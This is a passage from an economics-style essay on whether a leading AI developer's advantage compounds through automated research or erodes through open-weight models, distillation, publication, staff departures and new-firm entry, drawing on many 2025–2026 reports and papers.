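The 1.4 is the current pace of progress in AI software, which doubles in efficiency about every six months. The 4 is the assumed pace of progress under fully automated research, as a multiple of the current pace, and subtracting 1 leaves the extra progress. The 0.5 is the share of software progress assumed to matter for the quality of AI in the wider economy. The 0.25 is the share of the speed-up assumed to remain as a gap after imitation. Sytsma rounds the result down to 0.5.

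The least certain of these figures is the share that survives imitation, assumed to be a quarter. If it were a tenth, the result would be 0.21. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the leader's research became four times as fast and the follower's three times as fast, the extra progress would be 1 instead of 3, and the result would be 0.18. If both became four times as fast, the result would be zero.

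A further problem is that Sytsma uses the result as λ, which multiplies the gap. The calculation gives the extra progress that the leader makes in a year and keeps, which does not depend on how far ahead it already is, so it should enter the equation as a constant, like φ. Suppose the leader's AI starts 20% better and every other term is left out. After ten years, the leader's AI is about 180 times as good as the follower's if the gap grows by a constant 0.5 a year, but more than 500 billion times as good if λ is 0.5.

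The lead is large in both versions, but it compounds only in the second. In the first, the gap widens only while the follower has no automated research.

### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from the ranges. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of them. Between 39% and 62% of the runs reached a 100-fold gap in income within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Of those runs, 96% included self-improving research. A longer head start made the final gap larger but had almost no effect on how often the gap closed.

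These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma treats every value of λ between −0.30 and 0.50 as equally likely, so five-eighths of the runs have a positive λ, which guarantees in this model that the gap will widen. About 78% of the runs with self-improving research reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82, or about 5%, of the roughly 1,500 runs without it. The headline figure therefore depends mostly on how much of λ's range is above zero.

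Many leads that count as growing also stay modest. In the runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response combined limits on the leader's hardware with measures to slow its research. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving research, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

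### From countries to companies

Most of these variables have counterparts at an AI developer. Quality, use and hardware correspond to its models, customers and compute, and its revenue pays for more compute. Sytsma's model may understate how much a company can extend its lead by reinvesting, because the blocs in it benefit from hardware only by using AI more widely. A developer also spends compute on experiments, so revenue can improve its models even if it learns nothing from its customers.

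Other differences help the follower. A bloc's income limits how much it can invest, but a company can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, as xAI did, or use profits from another business, as Google can. A follower can also sell to the leader's customers, and if competition pushes prices down to cost, the leader has little profit to reinvest.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle that could compound a lead, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. But Todd also calculates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic started with less revenue, so the cycle did not protect OpenAI's lead and may have helped Anthropic catch up.

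Self-improving research applies to firms more directly than the rest of the model does, because it happens inside AI developers. Whether it is strong enough to make a lead compound depends on how quickly research gets harder.

### When faster progress speeds up research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

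If the next doubling takes three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting quicker as long as each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If each takes three times as many, the doublings slow down, taking two months, then three, then four and a half. The dividing line is exactly twice as many, which produces steady exponential growth.

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

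In the same example, suppose a second developer starts two months after the first, with the same chips, and neither learns from the other. If progress is exponential, the leader is always exactly one doubling ahead. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the leader is twice as efficient as the follower at month four, four times at month six and 16 times at month seven. If each doubling needs three times as many, the leader is never more than one doubling ahead, and the periods when the two are equally efficient grow from one month to two and a half, then to almost five.

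The follower is two months behind in all three versions. The capability gap is the progress the leader made in the last two months, so it grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when progress slows down. A lead can fade even if the follower copies nothing, because the leader reaches the harder problems first.

In the accelerating version, the doublings become infinitely fast at month eight, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits. A follower two months behind would reach the same limits two months later, so the leader might have an enormous advantage only briefly. That advantage would matter more if the leader could use it to secure something lasting, such as long contracts for chips or customers who are reluctant to switch.

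### Is r above 1?

Eth and Davidson's best evidence comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimates r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4 after allowing for improvements that these estimates miss.

But all this progress happened while researchers were getting more compute, which lets them run more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has automated all AI research and nobody deliberately slows it down.

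Eth and Davidson's estimate of r can be combined with Sytsma's equation, although neither report does this. If software improves at a rate of g a year, and two developers have equal compute and do not copy each other, a small gap between them grows at a rate λ of about g(1 − 1/r). At today's g of 1.4, an r of 1.5 gives a λ of 0.47, close to Sytsma's upper limit, and an r of 0.7 gives −0.6, below Sytsma's lower limit. Eth and Davidson's full range for r, 0.5 to 2, gives a λ anywhere from −1.4 to 0.7, so their evidence does not show whether a lead would compound or fade. Copying would lower λ further.

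The time needed to train each new model could also hold back acceleration. But Eth and Davidson point out that if the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs could fit into 20 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each cycle falls rapidly towards zero. It also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. That would be enough for a lead to compound, since compounding only requires progress to keep speeding up.

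Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could also accelerate its own progress by improving chip design and manufacturing, even if software improvements alone were too weak to do so. Better chips would do less than better software for any single AI developer's lead, because suppliers such as Nvidia sell chips to its rivals too. A company that designs its own chips, such as Google, would be better able to keep the benefit.

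### Whether more agents always help

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their example, in which two AI researchers get twice as much done as one, is unrealistic because researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. Growth models usually account for this with diminishing returns to extra researchers, but in those models there is still no limit to how fast enough researchers could make progress.

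Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the speed of research is limited because only so many researchers can contribute usefully at any moment. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it brought in, because they would have to make improvements, test them and then build on the results.

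AI research has the same problem. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A developer with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. The agents also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results. This should be easier for them than for people, because they can share code and records instantly. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

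The ceiling can rise as developers invent better ways to coordinate agents. Trammell describes three cases, depending on how fast these methods improve. The last column of the table is an inference about a developer whose rival follows the same path after a fixed delay.

| How fast coordination improves | What happens to progress | What happens to the lead in capability |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the amount of research effort grows | It accelerates if it would have done so without a ceiling | It keeps widening |
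| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | It accelerates more slowly | It widens more slowly |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | It may settle at a faster but steady pace | It may widen for a time, then stays constant |

A ceiling on how many agents can work usefully on a problem at once could also reduce the advantage of the developer with the most compute. Suppose the leader can run a million agents and a challenger can run 100,000. Without a ceiling, the leader has ten times as many useful agents. With a ceiling of 400,000, it has four times as many, and with a ceiling of 50,000, both developers get the same amount of useful research.

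This helps only challengers that are already near the ceiling, which may be too high for a small start-up to reach. The leader can also use its spare compute to train a larger model, serve more customers or work on other problems. And coordination methods are inventions that a developer can keep secret. If the leader can make good use of 400,000 agents while its challenger's methods work only up to 50,000, the leader's higher ceiling gives it another advantage.

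A ceiling on research speed can also protect a leader by preventing a challenger from catching up through higher spending. If both developers already have more agents than they can use, a challenger that is six months behind won't move any faster by spending twice as much. It will stay six months behind unless it copies the leader or finds a better approach.

Nobody knows how many agents can work on a research problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Finding the point where more agents stop helping would also show how much of a tenfold compute advantage a leader could use on that problem.

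### How much research has sped up so far

The best measurement from inside a developer is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

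METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on less well-defined work could be slower.

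Anthropic had a financial interest in the result, since the report appeared shortly before its planned stock market listing, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Yet Anthropic's earlier public statement was more cautious than its own figures. In August it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the same document. This makes it less likely that the estimate is simply promotion.

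Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities improve through better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this software speedup.

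Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling software progress with the same compute takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour would now have to increase tenfold. If labour substitutes for compute less well than Cotra assumes, the increase would have to be larger.

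Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which seems to support Cotra's figure. But surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to make such estimates accurately. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Either AI became much more useful in the following six months, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

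Narrower measures can give even larger numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that on Anthropic's recurring test of making training code run faster, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic also says its engineers produce eight times as much code as before, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity. Neither figure measures how much faster the company's models are improving.

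It helps challengers that a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally, a rival with half the leader's AI labour but the same compute for experiments would make about 71% as much progress in software. If it also had half the compute, it would make only 50% as much.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that progress gets harder over time, so developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the current pace. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

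Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November report weakens that point but does not refute his main argument, because progress could double in speed and then stay at the new pace, especially while developers keep adding compute. Cotra's arithmetic supports part of Naam's case, because it implies that AI's contribution to research has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra expects that contribution to grow quickly as the models improve, whereas Naam thinks diminishing returns will be too strong.

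The next year or two should help settle this. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old pace, a rival that stays six months behind will face a capability gap about twice as large as before, but the gap will stop growing. If the pace doubles again, the gap will double too, even if the rival is still six months behind.

METR's evidence does not yet show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic could have sped up more than the others, but METR suggests other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Determining whether the lead is compounding would require the same measurements inside OpenAI and Google.

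## How fast rivals obtain what the leader has found

A leader that speeds up its own research can still lose its advantage if rivals quickly learn what it has found. This spread of knowledge, called diffusion, seems to have slowed across the American economy. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared four possible reasons why fewer new firms have appeared and mark-ups have risen since about 1980: lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher entry costs and slower diffusion. Slower diffusion explained the most. In their model, when learning from the leader gets harder, followers fall further behind and invest less in catching up, and the leader faces less pressure to innovate.

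Akcigit and Ates mostly infer the slowdown from how well it fits the other trends, and do not establish its cause. Jo and Kim (2026), in *Heterogeneous innovations and growth under imperfect technology spillovers*, suggest that incumbents can exploit the time it takes rivals to learn. In their model, a challenger often has to build on the previous version of a product because it does not yet understand the current one.

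Suppose each improvement by the incumbent raises quality by 10%, and a challenger's bolder one raises it by 15%. The incumbent has just gone from 100 to 110, but the challenger understands only the old version, so it can reach only 115. If the incumbent improves again, it reaches 121 and keeps the market. If the challenger could learn the current version immediately, it would reach 126.5 and win. Steady small improvements therefore protect an incumbent only while rivals are slow to learn its latest version.

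Jo and Kim tested this using an American law that, from late 2000, made most patent applications public 18 months after filing. Before then, applications stayed secret until the patent office granted the patent. As the model predicts, faster disclosure weakened firms' incentive to improve their own products. In the model, shorter learning times also lead to more creative destruction and faster growth.

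AI agents are good at the small, measurable improvements that protect an incumbent in this model, but they can also help a challenger learn. The outcome depends on whether they speed up the incumbent's improvements more than the challenger's learning.

### Open-weight models

The easiest way for a firm to obtain a capability is to download a model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest estimate of how far these downloadable models lag the leader. On 3 December 2026, the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

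Other estimates of the lag are similar for general ability but longer for cyberattacks. The table combines Raschka's figure with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
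| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 |

The general lag has no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range. *How far behind are open models?* points out that such comparisons tend to make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a threshold may have had a lucky score, and closed models have more chances at one because benchmarks usually include more of them.

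The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long. Mozilla also estimates a faster doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both of Mozilla's trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but each new closed model could reopen the gap.

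Open-weight models have become more useful as well as higher-scoring. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025. They think GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and the earlier Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This ranking overstates their popularity, because most Claude users do not go through OpenRouter.

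This channel is widening for challengers outside AI. A battery start-up, for example, can run a research agent on its own chips, so no supplier can withdraw the agent or raise its price. Running an agent this way can also be very cheap. In AISI's tests, one simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

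A rival AI developer gains less from an open-weight model. It can use and modify the model, but the weights do not show how to build the next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included full information about the training data. Still, open-weight research agents would limit how long a leader could be the only developer automating its research. The RAND model's highest estimate of a compounding lead assumes that the leader is alone in doing so.

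The supply of open-weight models depends on a few companies' willingness to release them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, before Meta began moving towards closed ones. Alibaba has also shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. Amazon has moved in the other direction by releasing Ergo.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without having its weights. In distillation, it collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

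Rivals need surprisingly little data to distil a leading model, which means training their own model on its answers. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But the model being trained must be large enough. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

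Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a developer's compute several times as effective, but probably not ten times. If it made compute four times as effective, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have the equivalent of only 40% as much. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and developers still need to train reasoning models by trial and error.

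In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six developers in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns and called distillation the core of the developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies believe it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost.

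Anthropic now attributes distillation campaigns to seven developers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). These disclosures indicate the scale of distillation but do not measure how much it contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The U.S. agencies' claim is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A company that could copy most of what it needed would have less reason to run so many experiments.

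A quick follow-up also doesn't prove copying. In February, Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cheaper version of Opus. Fast Company Middle East says nothing suggests that GLM-5 borrowed from Opus, and a week is too short to train such a model. The two models also weren't very close in capability. GLM-5 scored 147 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, level with a Google model from June 2025, while Opus 4.6 scored 155.

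Anthropic has responded with stricter account checks, information-sharing with other developers, and tools that detect suspicious patterns of use. These measures should make large campaigns harder. But Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a developer can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop.

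Automated research makes distillation more valuable. A research agent's transcript records each step of its work, including the failures. Reed finds that such records are missing from the internet, and a rival with enough of them could train its own model to do research. The leader can prevent this by using its best agents only on its own projects, where no customer sees what they produce.

### Publication and secrecy

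Developers that keep their methods secret still reveal a lot by releasing a product. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model, which worked through problems at length before answering. Several rivals followed within months, some with several times less training compute. DeepSeek's R1 took 4.3 months to match the early version of o1 on one measure. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

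Once one developer has succeeded, others know that the goal is achievable and put more effort into it. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile. Automation should strengthen the effect, because AI agents are suited to checkable tasks such as matching a known score.

Yet a rival that imitates faster may still fall further behind in capability. Suppose a rival needs two months to work out a new method and three months to train a model with it, so it is five months behind. AI agents then halve the time the first step takes, which cuts the lag to four months. If the leader is now improving twice as fast, those four months bring as much progress as eight months did before, and the capability gap has grown by 60%. To keep the gap constant, the rival would have to cut its lag to two and a half months, which is less time than the training run alone takes.

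The details that would help rivals most are becoming harder to get. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. The patent law that Jo and Kim studied would do little to help rivals get these details, because a company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

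Leaders also benefit from what developers publish. An incumbent can read a challenger's papers and inspect its open-weight models, and it usually has more compute for applying what it learns. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that exchanging ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Staff who leave to found rivals

Employees who leave also take secrets with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, later founded Thinking Machines Lab with several people who had led the final stages of training GPT-4o, which shape how the model behaves. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that concentrating so much hands-on knowledge in one new company could speed up its progress. The team could bring years of experience of what had failed, which papers rarely report.

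Staff moves between companies do not always help challengers, because the richest developers can attract other companies' staff with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Trammell observes that automated researchers will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor, and that in some growth models this would greatly speed up technological progress. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* summarises Trammell's earlier paper on such models, which try to explain why economic growth has not accelerated even though the number of researchers has grown enormously. In these models, extra researchers develop new products rather than speed up progress on existing ones, because each innovator needs a monopoly on something to recover the cost of inventing it.

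Suppose 1,000 researchers are divided equally among ten similar products, and each group of 100 raises the efficiency of making its product by 2% a year. After ten years, each product is made 22% more efficiently. If all 1,000 worked on one product and progress rose in proportion, efficiency would grow by 20% a year and be about six times as high after ten years. AI researchers could all keep working on one product, whereas human researchers spread out because someone with a good idea can earn more by selling a slightly different product.

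Trammell doubts that the economy has been this wasteful. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under the usual assumptions of such models, permanently reducing the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. Trammell takes this as a sign that the spread of researchers over more products is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate. Putting more researchers on one product might also add very little, as in Trammell's later work on the limits of parallel research.

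If those doubts are right, keeping researchers in one firm raises growth by less, but challengers still lose a source of knowledge. More of what a developer knows will be stored in its AI agents' records, which a departing employee cannot legally take, and fewer people may understand the whole system.

For a while, automation could make it easier for researchers to leave the leader and start rivals. A senior researcher who once needed a hundred colleagues to do this might now need ten and a large compute budget. Departing researchers may therefore bring rivals more of the leader's knowledge while people still choose the research problems, and less once agents do that too.

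### Access to the best models

A developer can slow several of these channels at once by not selling its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an American government assessment found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

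The restriction did not prevent others from developing the capability, but five months is a long time when a model can also do research. During that time, the selected organisations had a better tool than their competitors, and Anthropic itself could use the model throughout.

Rivals can learn even less from a model that a company uses only internally. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Competitors cannot distil such a model because they cannot query it, and unless they learn what it can do, they do not know what to imitate.

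The open-weight lag also understates how far ahead the leaders are, because it compares only public models and leaves out internal ones. Raschka acknowledges that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader's internal model were six months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model three months behind the public model would be nine months behind the internal one.

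Withholding a model is expensive because the developer gives up the revenue from selling it. A rival that sells its own model can also win the developer's customers and use the money to buy compute. A leader is therefore more likely to withhold its best model if using it for research is worth more than selling it, or if its rivals withhold theirs. Automated research makes internal use more valuable, so this channel will probably keep narrowing at the frontier even as older capabilities spread more widely.

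Even a model on sale may come with restrictions. By 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms barred them from using its services to build a competing product. Such terms hardly matter to a drug start-up, but a challenger in AI must get permission or do its research with its own models or open-weight ones. The terms are hard to enforce, because an agent that speeds up training code does much the same work for a rival as for any other customer. But if AI developers begin selling drugs or accounting software, more of their customers will become competitors, and a ban on building competing products could affect start-ups far outside AI.

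## Whether new firms displace established ones or are bought by them

Far more firms use AI than build it, and most of the evidence on how AI affects competition among the firms that use it is about entry, the number of new firms that start up. To displace an incumbent, a new firm also has to survive, grow and take the incumbent's customers, rather than those of other small firms or people who bought nothing before.

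Suppose an industry has annual sales of $1 billion and normally gains 100 new firms each year, each selling $100,000 in its first year. If AI raises entry by 20%, the 20 extra firms sell $2 million in total, or 0.2% of the market. That would barely affect an incumbent with half the market. One of the 20 might still replace it in ten years, but a count of new firms can't show whether any will, or which one.

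### More new firms, most of them small

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, report that generative AI led to a large increase in new firms in the United States. They used records of what people ask Claude to do to identify industries whose tasks suit generative AI. They then used a business directory covering 2020 to 2024 to compare entry in the more exposed half of industries with the less exposed half. After 2022, the number of new firms rose over 20% more in the more exposed half. The whole increase came from firms that started with fewer employees than was typical for their industry.

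The records of Claude's use date from December 2024, so an industry could look exposed because it already had many start-ups using Claude. Bena and colleagues got similar results with data from Microsoft's Copilot, which has the same problem, but their ranking of industries also agrees fairly well with older rankings based on job descriptions. The much smaller effect in their other data is a bigger reason for caution. In Census Bureau figures on applications for a business tax number, the exposed half gained only 3.8% more. The Bureau groups businesses into about 20 broad sectors, which makes the comparison less precise, but 20% still looks like the upper end of AI's effect.

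In exposed industries, entry rose most in counties with few workers specialised in the industry and in states with little venture capital. This supports the argument that new firms can now rent skills they once had to find locally.

Much of the growth in American business applications since late 2022 may consist of people working for themselves. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, followed applications in 19 sectors from October 2022 to March 2026. They rose by 46% in professional services, which is highly exposed to AI, and by 7% in construction, which is not. But total applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell. They fell less in exposed sectors, though Gallacher's fitted line still implies a drop of about 9% in professional services.

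Gallacher acknowledges that other explanations are hard to rule out with only 19 sectors. Finance is the most exposed sector, but its applications grew by less than 7%. Still, the timing fits AI better than a recovery from the pandemic, because the link between exposure and applications faded during 2023 and then strengthened from May 2024, as the models improved.

Future rivals to incumbents are more likely to be found among start-ups that might attract venture capital. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses two databases of such firms to compare 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state. After ChatGPT's release, markets more exposed to generative AI gained about 6% more new start-ups per quarter, but the number of active start-ups rose by only about 1%. Higher entry raises the total only slowly. If a market has 100 start-ups and gains 10 a year,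 a 6% rise in entry adds 0.6 a year, so the total is only about 1% higher after two years even if all the extra firms survive.

Venture capital firms with more exposed portfolios also made about 7% more first investments, but the average first investment was 12% smaller, as one would expect if AI made it cheaper to test whether an idea works. The study's main weakness is that its sample leaves out businesses that never seek venture capital. The size of the entry effect is also uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues define exposed markets as those above the median but sometimes describe the 6% as the effect of full exposure.

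*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses China's company register, which covers over 12 million new firms from 2021 to 2024. It divides the country into cells of about five square kilometres and compares cells where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents each gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. This adds up to 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. Patents in other fields did not predict a similar surge, so AI expertise seems to have mattered more than general inventiveness.

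Small firms, those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), account for the entire increase, and entry by larger firms fell. But "larger" covers more than half of all new Chinese firms, so the fall is weak evidence about big business. A more serious problem with comparing neighbouring cells is that some founders may have registered in a district known for AI instead of the one next door, in which case the 6% includes firms that would have existed anyway.

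The quality of the extra products is also unclear. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new technology products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mainly because more people launched products alone, but teams kept their advantage in the top ranks. The number of top ranks is limited, so if solo launches multiply without winning more of them, each one has a worse chance than before. Kim and Kang give no effect sizes, and votes measure early enthusiasm, which may not lead to sales. A solo founder whose product does well can also hire a team later.

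### Whether older firms have lost anything

Bena and colleagues found that in exposed industries, employment at firms in their first two years rose by 7.4%, while employment at older firms did not change significantly. The new firms may still have taken jobs from older ones, because the loss would be too small to detect. If an industry employed 1,000 people, 30 of them at firms in their first two years, a 7.4% rise at those firms would add about two jobs. Even if both came from older firms, those firms would lose only 0.2% of their staff.

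Employment is a poor measure of competition when AI lets firms sell more with fewer people. Gupta and colleagues found that among start-ups founded before ChatGPT, those whose jobs were more exposed to AI cut staff but became more likely to have high sales and to raise money. In a separate comparison of about 465,000 American firms, exposure to AI reduced employment by about 12% at the youngest firms and by about 3% at large firms over 25 years old. The larger drop at young firms could be mistaken for a loss of market share.

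Better measures would be the share of an industry's sales that goes to firms founded since 2022, and how often the largest firms lose their place. Both take years to change. Two years after Google was founded, data on search companies would not have shown that it was going to displace its competitors.

Many new firms may not be competing for incumbents' customers. Among start-ups founded in 2023 or later whose websites had enough information, Bena and colleagues classified 43% as "AI-native", meaning that their product depends on generative AI. An AI video tool, for example, might take work from camera crews without taking customers from other software companies.

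About 95% of the AI-native start-ups rely on outside AI services for a meaningful part of their product, and only 1.3% build core models or infrastructure. A start-up that relies on an outside service could win customers from an established software company and then lose them to its supplier, which can raise its prices or launch a similar product.

### What AI has done for established firms

The best evidence that AI favours large firms predates ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used CVs and job adverts to measure the employment of AI specialists at publicly listed American firms between 2010 and 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in the specialists' share of staff was associated with about 20% more sales growth over the eight years. The link was much stronger at firms that were already large. Industries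 that invested more in AI also became more concentrated, as Firooz and colleagues found too.

To test whether AI was causing the growth, Babina and colleagues looked at firms that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. Those firms found it easier to hire AI graduates once the technology took off, and they grew faster too. The growth came from new products. Firms that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker did not rise. AI seems to have made it cheaper to develop products, and large firms benefited most.

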